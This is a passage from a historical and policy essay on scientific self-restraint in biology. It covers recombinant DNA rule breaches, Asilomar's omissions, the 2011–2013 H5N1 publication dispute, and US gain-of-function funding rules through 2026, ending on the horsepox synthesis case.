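In January 1977 the NIH advisory committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, subject to further data. Researchers could not use it until the NIH director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard of the approval third-hand by telephone and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used it to clone the rat growth hormone gene, which suggests that the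 misunderstanding was common in the building.

Cook-Deegan writes in his introduction that the group learned of the mistake on 1 March, but in his fuller account he says Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February. Yi, drawing on the university's report to the NIH, also gives 4 February. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman again that the plasmid was not certified. The group had therefore kept working with the bacteria for weeks after learning that this broke the rules. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April.

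The university announced its success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach. A reporter who had heard rumours of it telephoned Boyer, and the university began to investigate. On 30 September *Science* published a report by Nicholas Wade under the headline "Recombinant DNA: NIH rules broken in insulin gene project". The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under the rules when a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments.

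The Senate held hearings that November, and neither the university nor the NIH took further action. Two decades later a patent lawsuit produced new documents, and a federal judge questioned whether the original investigations had found the whole truth. The university was appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote, and parts of the story were still disputed.

The breach endangered nobody. The NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977, and it was technically safer than the plasmid Ullrich used instead. But the case shows how slowly a breach could surface, even with written rules, a federal office, jealous competitors and a published result. Almost eight months passed between the laboratory meeting and Wade's report, longer than the moratorium had lasted. A visitor who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the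 NIH rules". In 1974, before anyone was building a company or racing for a result, the same community had stopped work at the request of eleven people.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

Most participants at Asilomar were doing recombinant DNA research or planned to. The people who ran the sessions chose many of the others. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the participants that they were not competent to weigh the risks of the experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control genetic engineering and who would benefit from it, but decided against it.

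The usual defence of leaving the rules to scientists is that only specialists understood the experiments well enough to write workable ones, and that a wider debate followed anyway. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this argument in 1976. After a rowdy hearing about a new laboratory at Harvard, the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents that included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended rules close to the NIH guidelines. The city made those recommendations law.

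This suggests that the scientists had not written the rules merely to suit themselves. It also weakens the claim that outsiders could not have taken part in 1975, since a group of residents mastered the subject within months. Secrecy would not have kept them out either, because Berg's committee had already published its concerns.

### Ethics and weapons off the agenda

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. Berg and Singer later wrote, in reply to critics, that the exclusion was deliberate. They said that the participants had only a few days and that it was too early to discuss such speculative and distant applications.

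That answer is fair for altering human genes, which nobody could yet do. It is less convincing for weapons, because the experiments in the letter included making bacteria more toxic or harder to treat. Many people thought diplomacy was dealing with that danger. In the teaching case *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) notes that fears of deliberate misuse were fading in the early 1970s as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on biological weapons.

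The Soviet Union signed that ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, in 1972. It then secretly expanded its weapons programme, in part to exploit the new genetics, and Russia did not admit this until 1992. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have swayed a government prepared to break a treaty. But the programme shows the limits of a moratorium that relies on reputation and open publication, since neither constrained military scientists working in secret. The moratorium provided no way to find out whether any of them carried out a deferred experiment before February 1975.

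### Stanford's patent

Cohen described the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his signature. The university applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. The filing deadline was close because Cohen and Boyer had first published the method a year earlier.

Applying for the patent did not break the moratorium, since it covered experiments Cohen and Boyer had already done. The objection was that Stanford was unfairly claiming ownership of a technique while some of its scientists were asking everyone else to go slowly with it. Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing office, reported this concern to the administration two weeks before Asilomar. Berg worried that news of the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants seem not to have heard of it.

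Stanford's lawyer asked two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, Morrow and Robert Helling, to sign statements that they were not inventors, and both refused. Helling argued that even a narrow list of inventors had to include Mertz and Morrow. He tried to raise the matter with Cohen at Asilomar, but by his account Cohen would not discuss it.

Cohen replied to his critics that Stanford had pursued the patent and that he would not profit personally. He thought any income from publicly funded research should go to a university rather than to private business. He also argued in 1976 that the patent would improve safety, because Stanford would let companies use the method only if they followed the NIH guidelines.

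The idea had some merit, because a licence could reach companies that the NIH did not fund. But Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights. Yi finds little evidence that licensing controlled anyone in the races that followed, and a licence would have come too late to enforce the moratorium. The patent mainly changed the incentives. In March 1975 the US patent office allowed most of the claims on the method, and a year later Boyer co-founded Genentech to exploit it.

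Genentech won the race to clone the human insulin gene partly because of the safety guidelines. Its rivals wanted to use natural human DNA, which the guidelines allowed only in a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so he arranged for chemists to synthesise the gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Yi suggests that without Asilomar someone else might have won. Mertz had given up the chance to be the first person to clone a gene, and she was never legally recognised as an inventor.

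### Fifty years later

Most scientists came to believe the original fears were exaggerated. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, researchers had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Watson had already called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Later evidence supports him on the size of the danger, but nobody had that evidence in 1974, and finding out how to proceed was worth a seven-month delay. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978, contrary to the common worry that temporary restrictions become permanent.

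In 1977, while Congress and city councils were debating the research, Berg told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again. By 1995 he and Singer thought scientists had benefited from being open.

Recent histories are more critical of what the organisers left out. Yi calls the moratorium's intention laudable but thinks it failed to address the commercial motives already emerging. Distillations still describes the halt as an unprecedented show of allegiance that nobody has repeated, although influenza researchers announced a narrower pause in 2012.

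In February 2025 Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute held an anniversary meeting on the future of biotechnology. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by Marken, who helped run one of the meeting's five themes, argues that the participants in the 1975 conference essentially equated physical containment with safety. That approach does not help with organisms meant for release, such as modified crops. The 2025 participants failed to produce a joint statement, according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French group that monitors genetic engineering. The 1975 conference had an easier task, because its members all used similar methods and wanted permission to resume the same kind of work.

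### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune defences, which evolved to recognise ordinary molecules, might fail to stop it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a public warning of the danger by 38 scientists, and researchers in many countries are now considering the question.

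Nobody has made a mirror organism, but scientists might be able to in the next ten to thirty years, according to the research organisation RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). The warning has come at a much earlier stage of research than the Berg letter, whose signatories could already do the experiments they wanted to defer. This makes restraint easier, because no laboratory has to give up a result it could soon achieve. The danger is still hypothetical, as the one Szilard warned of was in 1935, but this time leading specialists accept it. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea.

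Even so, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists must decide where useful chemistry ends and steps towards an organism begin. The Berg letter covered experiments that researchers could recognise at once. Restricting work towards a distant goal is harder, because a laboratory can make many of the necessary parts for other reasons.

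Unlike the moratorium, the call also has no end date. Its supporters want nobody ever to create mirror bacteria unless the danger turns out to be unreal, so they cannot offer sceptics a conference after which work resumes. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. By November 2026 the policy discussion was still at an early stage. Nobody could make a mirror bacterium yet, so nobody had had to choose between keeping to the call and being the first to make one.

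## The review of finished H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2013

In the autumn of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had an unpublished paper reporting that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died, so a form that spread easily between people could have caused a severe pandemic.

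The Berg letter asked biologists to postpone the riskiest experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their H5N1 experiments, so the US government's advisers could only try to keep the methods out of print. Flu researchers separately agreed to pause further experiments of the same kind. Both papers had been published in full by the end of June 2012, and the pause lasted until January 2013.

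### Funding without a check for misuse

In 2006 the NIH convened a panel on bird flu, which recommended studying how the virus might evolve to spread from person to person. The NIH then funded both teams to do this research. The panel had concentrated on laboratory safety. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature*, quotes panel member Robert Webster as saying that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

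In 2004 a National Academies committee had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, including ones that make a pathogen spread more easily or infect new species. Paul Keim, the acting chair of the NSABB, said the flu projects did both. In early 2007 the NSABB had proposed guidelines for spotting such work, but the government mostly didn't act on them because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

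Fouchier was familiar with the problem because he had served on the advisory board for a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier used the code when he started the project and was convinced that his work complied. Under the code, scientists were meant to think about misuse, but they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

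In September 2011 Fouchier described his results at a flu conference in Malta. He called the findings "very bad news" and said that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, according to press reports collected in Sandman's *Science versus Spin* (2012). Officials responsible for preventing terrorism took notice.

### The advice to redact

According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors also recognised that someone might misuse the results. The US government asked the NSABB to review both papers. On 12 October eight board members began receiving copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterwards, and the rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

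On 21 November the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never before advised restricting a paper. In 2005 it had approved two papers on reviving the 1918 flu virus, and Keim later wished it had spent more time on them.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uncomfortable with redaction, which he saw as a slippery slope. He changed his mind after the evidence convinced him that others could repeat the work too easily. Another board member, Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that publication could not be undone.

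The board's members published their reasons in a January 2012 statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged that the possible harm from full publication was "of unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits. They thought publishing the papers without the methods would still alert governments to the need to prepare for a natural pandemic. They also compared their situation to the one faced by physicists who worked on nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

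The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the NIH, announced the advice on 20 December, so many accounts date it to that month. Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, points out that the editors could legally have printed the papers anyway, and that no American rule stopped the researchers from putting them online. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to redact the papers, but only if the government created a way to give the full versions to people who needed them.

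### The pause on experiments

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause some of their research for 60 days. The pause covered work that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012) noted that their letter did not include a promise to delay publication.

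The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and for governments to decide how to oversee it. Fouchier acknowledged that they were also worried that a government might stop such research. By pausing voluntarily, they kept more control over when it would resume. The NIH and other American agencies said they would observe the pause too. This gave it more force because the NIH was funding both teams' work.

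Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the studies, said researchers were concerned about agreeing to an open-ended halt. Osterholm welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

### Who needed the methods?

A redacted paper could warn the world about H5N1 as well as a full one, so the dispute was about whether the omitted details would help health officials enough to justify the risk of publishing them.

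Supporters of full publication mainly argued that the details would improve surveillance. Laboratories that knew which genetic changes mattered could look for them in samples from infected birds and people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that countries that found them "should act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". Supporters also hoped the results would help officials choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

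More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that the work was valuable as basic science and as a warning. But according to Scientific American's *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work*, they also said that surveillance systems were poorly equipped to detect such changes and that large benefits were unlikely soon. Some members of the NSABB later added that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so looking for the published changes could distract from more important ones.

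Opponents of full publication feared both deliberate misuse and accidents. Fouchier replied that the work was too difficult to appeal to terrorists. The board also worried that publishing the methods would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely. Osterholm trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely, but he was less sure that every vaccine company or university that might follow them would do the same.

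Many scientists saw the advice as a threat to their freedom, even though it was not binding. Sandman thought publishing a paper after the government had persuaded a major journal to withdraw its acceptance would be a daunting career move for anyone. He considered the board's advice an exceptional response to an exceptional virus, but understood why scientists who often wrote about H5N1 feared it would set a precedent.

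Sandman also accused both sides of choosing evidence to suit their case. Some supporters of publication said both that H5N1 was not especially dangerous and that the papers could help prevent a horrific pandemic. These claims could both be true if the laboratory viruses were fairly mild but nature might produce a worse one. But it is hard to argue consistently that the experiments were alarming enough to justify urgent action by health officials and also too artificial to worry anyone else.

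### The WHO meeting in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers, to discuss the papers. Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim and Fauci took part, as did the journals' editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security.

The group favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). But everyone agreed that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted details. The group also extended the pause on experiments, without setting an end date, until the relevant authorities had determined the safety conditions for further work.

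The teams had altered viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed that countries would share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Countries that had supplied samples might reasonably object if an American board kept the results from them. Sandman told CIDRAP News that the large number of scientists present and the WHO's wish to protect this fragile agreement probably tilted the meeting against restrictions.

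### The second NSABB vote

The US government asked the NSABB to consider revised versions of the papers at a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The revised papers clarified the results and included more about the benefits and safety of the work. The researchers had also explained in Geneva that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised.

Fouchier's earlier statements had contributed to the confusion. In November he had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In January ABC News toured his laboratory and reported that all 40 ferrets in the experiment had died. Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or his institution had disputed this at the time. From February Fouchier described the virus in much less alarming terms. Sandman infers that he wanted to attract interest at first and to calm people down later.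 The board had to rely partly on Fouchier's account when it reassessed the danger, although he wanted to publish.

Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws would prevent any quick system for sharing the details selectively. The board therefore had to choose between supporting publication of the full methods and opposing publication of the papers altogether. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which described a less harmful hybrid virus. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

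NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses in them did not appear to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought new evidence about H5N1 in the wild made the results more useful for surveillance, and feared that redaction would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought that Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, and that his paper could directly help someone misuse them.

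David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, said that no new data had convinced him that the virus was less dangerous. Keim said that even the 12 members in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty. The board still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly harmful and transmissible through the air.

On 20 April Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full.

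### Was the second review biased?

On 12 April Osterholm wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". *Nature* obtained a leaked copy, which Maher describes in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm complained that most of the invited experts did this kind of flu research themselves, and that the NIH had not invited disinterested scientists he had recommended. He also said no front-line surveillance workers had spoken, and called the classified security briefing incomplete and useless.

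Osterholm thought that dropping redaction only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the board about a further result, and Osterholm expected a paper on it to raise the same difficulties.

Patterson rejected the charge in a letter of 25 April. She said the NIH had wanted only a rigorous discussion, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), a report from CIDRAP News, the news service of Osterholm's own research centre. She said the NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm, and that it had no record of the experts he said he had suggested. She also pointed out that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance, that many members had found the security briefing helpful, and that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself.

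The two letters contradict each other on whether Osterholm suggested speakers, and they do not prove that anyone arranged the meeting to get a particular result. Osterholm supported such research and voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so he was not simply an opponent. Six members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, so the agenda did not silence dissent.

The conflict of interest is easier to establish. The NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board that reviewed them and helped fund some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the thought of offending the agency had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in voting for both papers. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". The members may also have made the same errors, because they got many of their facts from researchers who favoured publication.

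### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. According to Arms Control Law, many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no legal power to do so directly, so they turned to export controls intended to stop the spread of weapons. European rules required a licence to export applied research of this kind, but exempted fundamental research.

Fouchier argued that his work was fundamental research, although van der Bruggen noted that he had elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Fouchier at first said he would submit the revised paper without a licence, as CIDRAP News (2012) reported. Doing so might have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it in April.

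The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre had already received its licence and so had no case (van der Bruggen 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). The appeal court did not decide whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said that most people still thought researchers needed one, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying.

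*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Why redaction failed

The board recommended redaction before anyone had built a system for sharing the removed details. Someone would have had to decide who could read them, send them securely to laboratories around the world, and take responsibility for any leak. The American government said in December 2011 that it was working on one. By March 2012, officials had concluded that they could not set up such a system quickly.

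In 1940 Breit's committee managed to share withheld fission papers among a limited number of researchers. But it dealt with a small group of physicists, mostly in one country and under the pressure of war. The flu results were meant to help health officials wherever H5N1 was circulating, so the approved readers would have had to include people in many countries with different laws.

Many people also already knew much of what the papers contained. Fouchier had described his results in Malta before the board began its review, and many flu researchers had read the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Ebright had argued that the NIH should never have funded the work, but he considered the board's reversal practical. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he said "information that's not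 born classified can't be reborn as classified" and expected the remaining details to leak online.

The participants in Geneva thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts, because neither team had used new methods. This weakened the case for redaction, although Casadevall had supported it because the work was easy to repeat. Redaction would have been most useful against people who could follow the methods but not reconstruct them, and nobody knew how many such people there were.

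No single body could enforce redaction everywhere. The NSABB and the WHO group could only advise. The Dutch government could require a licence for Fouchier's paper but had no authority over Kawaoka's. Keim and several colleagues still thought publishing with controlled access to the data would have been best.

An earlier review could have prevented much of this difficulty. On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to check certain research for dual-use risks before funding it.

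### Did the two restraints hold?

The restraint on publication delayed both papers. Either journal could have printed its paper without American permission, and the authors could have posted the papers online, although Fouchier would have risked prosecution in the Netherlands. None of them did so before the US government agreed to publication and the Dutch government granted its licence. Kawaoka's paper appeared more than five months after the board's first recommendation, and Fouchier's after seven months.

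The board had wanted the methods to stay out of print indefinitely, but it withdrew that advice before either journal had published a redacted paper. The restraint ended by agreement rather than because someone broke it. It probably could not have lasted, because the journals had agreed to it only on condition that the government set up a system for sharing the methods, which the government did not do.

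The pause on experiments lasted much longer than its original 60 days. In autumn 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers with approval from their governments and institutions should resume the experiments. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over, saying its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

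*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (Epstein, 2025) records no breach of the pause during the year, so as far as anyone knows, it held. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, the pause had no inspectors, and a laboratory that had not signed could have continued its research without breaking a promise.

The signatories also decided for themselves when to end the pause. They had extended it until authorities settled the safety conditions, but they ended it when only some authorities had done so. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the United States and Japan had not finished their reviews. Kawaoka had to wait for new American guidelines, while Fouchier planned to restart his non-NIH-funded work within weeks.

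Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had assessed whether the benefits outweighed the risks. He also complained that the WHO and NIH had not held the broad, Asilomar-like discussion they had promised. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that there had still been no independent assessment, but said the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and clearer explanations of safety measures.

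### Benefits and harms since publication

Casadevall told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that before the experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 had the biological capacity to spread between mammals. A redacted paper would also have revealed that it could, so this benefit does not show that it was right to publish the methods.

Evidence that the details have helped is much weaker. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports that it is hard to find definitive evidence that knowing such mutations will help predict or prevent a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch went further when H5N1 was spreading among animals in the United States. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Little to be gained through gain-of-function research, says expert*, he says that health officials most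 needed to know which animals and people were infected and how ill they became. He says he could not think of any way gain-of-function studies would have helped answer those questions.

Lipsitch's argument was about the immediate response to an outbreak, so it does not rule out that the papers could help in choosing vaccines. *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2015) describes how flu experts meet twice a year to choose seasonal vaccine strains from surveillance data and also consider vaccines for new animal viruses. To show that the papers had helped, someone would need to identify a decision that their results improved.

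Nobody has publicly traced an attack or outbreak to the papers. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the board's fears were unreasonable, because the event it feared was unlikely but could have been catastrophic. The public also might not know if a government had used the methods in secret.

In 2013 Kawaoka's laboratory had two accidents with laboratory-made flu viruses, a spill and a needle prick, one week apart. Both carried a low risk of infection, but The Intercept (2022) obtained letters in which staff at a funding agency accused the university of neglecting precautions that Kawaoka had promised. They particularly objected to a plan to let researchers quarantine at home even after a high-risk exposure to altered H5N1.

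In December 2019 the air hose on a trainee's respirator came loose for a few seconds in a room used for an H5N1 transmission experiment. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account, *Dec. 9, 2019*, the ferrets were in filtered cages and staff had already disinfected the work area. The university has rejected later criticism of how it handled the incidents. Redacting the 2012 paper would not have prevented accidents in Kawaoka's laboratory, which already had the methods, but it might have discouraged other laboratories from taking the same risks.

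## Funding rules and restricted details in biology since H5N1

The NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers after the experiments were finished, and redaction failed partly because nobody was ready to hold the redacted details. Governments and scientists have since tried to address both problems. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, so there is no result to withhold. When a hazardous result already exists, researchers can publish the conclusion and leave the sensitive details with a custodian, who decides who may see them.

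### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. In an FAQ that November, the government explained that accidents at federal laboratories earlier in the year had made officials reconsider the risks (U.S. Government, 2014).

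The pause was strictest where the government had the most control over the money. Officials halted experiments under federal contracts, made the pause voluntary for those under existing grants, and encouraged researchers with other funding to join it. The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to check whether their experiments were covered by the pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

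The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year, with the NSABB drafting recommendations and the National Academies holding conferences to discuss them, but it took more than three years. The flu researchers who paused their own work in 2012 had decided for themselves when to resume. This time the funder decided, and a laboratory that disagreed could only look for money elsewhere.

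A funding pause is easier to check than a promise among scientists, because an agency knows which projects it has paid for. But its records can't show whether someone else paid for the same experiments.

The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). Officials from across the Department of Health and Human Services would now review certain projects before the NIH could fund them. The new framework covered any pathogen, not just the three viruses under the pause, if researchers had made it more transmissible or more harmful and it was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The scientists who scored grant applications could flag such a project, but the flag did not affect its score.

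CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts welcomed the framework but thought it did not settle how researchers should report findings in journals. An approved project could therefore still lead to a dispute like the one over the H5N1 papers.

The reviews also reached few projects. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper, the NSABB acknowledged that the American policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant research.

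### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would send more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, had prompted the change.

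Universities prepared for the new rules to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to produce a new policy. The president implied that such research could have caused the pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

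The NIH quickly stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, announcing the change in its *Implementation Update*. In June it told researchers how it would terminate or suspend existing projects. The White House missed its deadline in September. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

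The US government finally issued its policy on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund research that could turn out to be dangerous, but only after an outside body has reviewed it and recommended how to proceed.

The lead scientist must first declare in writing whether a proposed project falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh its risks and benefits. The outside body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their projects were not risky. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

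The policy also bars the use of federal money to help create mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. The ban gives some force to the scientists' call not to make mirror bacteria, at least in laboratories that depend on American grants.

By mid-November 2026 the new review process was not yet fully working. NIH had said in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own detailed requirements. Agencies had until about 17 November to issue guidance, and Harvard Medical School was still advising researchers to watch for it in *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November. Projects that might eventually pass review were therefore stopped as firmly as those the policy bans.

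The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories could block research needed to deal with infectious diseases (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter controls, thought the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

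Their concern is reasonable, because the ban depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers might read that phrase so broadly that they stop useful vaccine research, or so narrowly that they approve another project like the H5N1 experiments.

### Who has to obey

The 2026 policy sets conditions on federal money and does not make any experiment a crime. Its requirements therefore depend on who funds the work and where it takes place.

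| Research | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Dangerous research with federal money | Bans the funding |
| Possibly dangerous research with federal money | Requires outside review first |
| Either kind with private money, at an institution that also receives federal life-science funds | Requires the institution to identify the work and report it every year, and encourages it to stop dangerous research |
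| Either kind at an institution without federal funds | Encourages equivalent oversight, and warns that neglecting it may affect future funding |
| Either kind at a foreign laboratory without American funds | Imposes no duty, but encourages all countries to stop dangerous research |

The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. It has left private funding to a working group of officials, who will consider further rules or laws.

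Funding conditions still constrain most American universities, because a university that conceals a dangerous project risks losing money for all its other life-science research. They have much less effect on a company that has never applied for a federal grant.

### Horsepox and the limits of public funding

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Critics did not fear horsepox itself, but it is related to smallpox, a deadly human disease that vaccination had eradicated, and they worried that the paper would make it easier for someone to bring smallpox back.

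Evans and Noyce worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman headed Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the American company that paid for the project. The American funding pause did not apply to private money. It also covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, so it would not have stopped the project even if the NIH had paid for it.

The team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Edward Jenner, who pioneered vaccination in the 1790s, may have used horsepox rather than cowpox, so horsepox was a plausible starting point. Evans also argued that advances in biology had already made it possible to recreate such viruses, and that governments needed to acknowledge this. The journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

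Critics doubted both benefits, the vaccine and the warning to governments. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on biological weapons, argued that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the commercial case weaker. Specialists already knew that the work was possible. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, agreed that it was "hardly a secret" to anyone familiar with the field, but argued that most other people would not have connected it to dangerous viruses until news reports about horsepox explained the connection.

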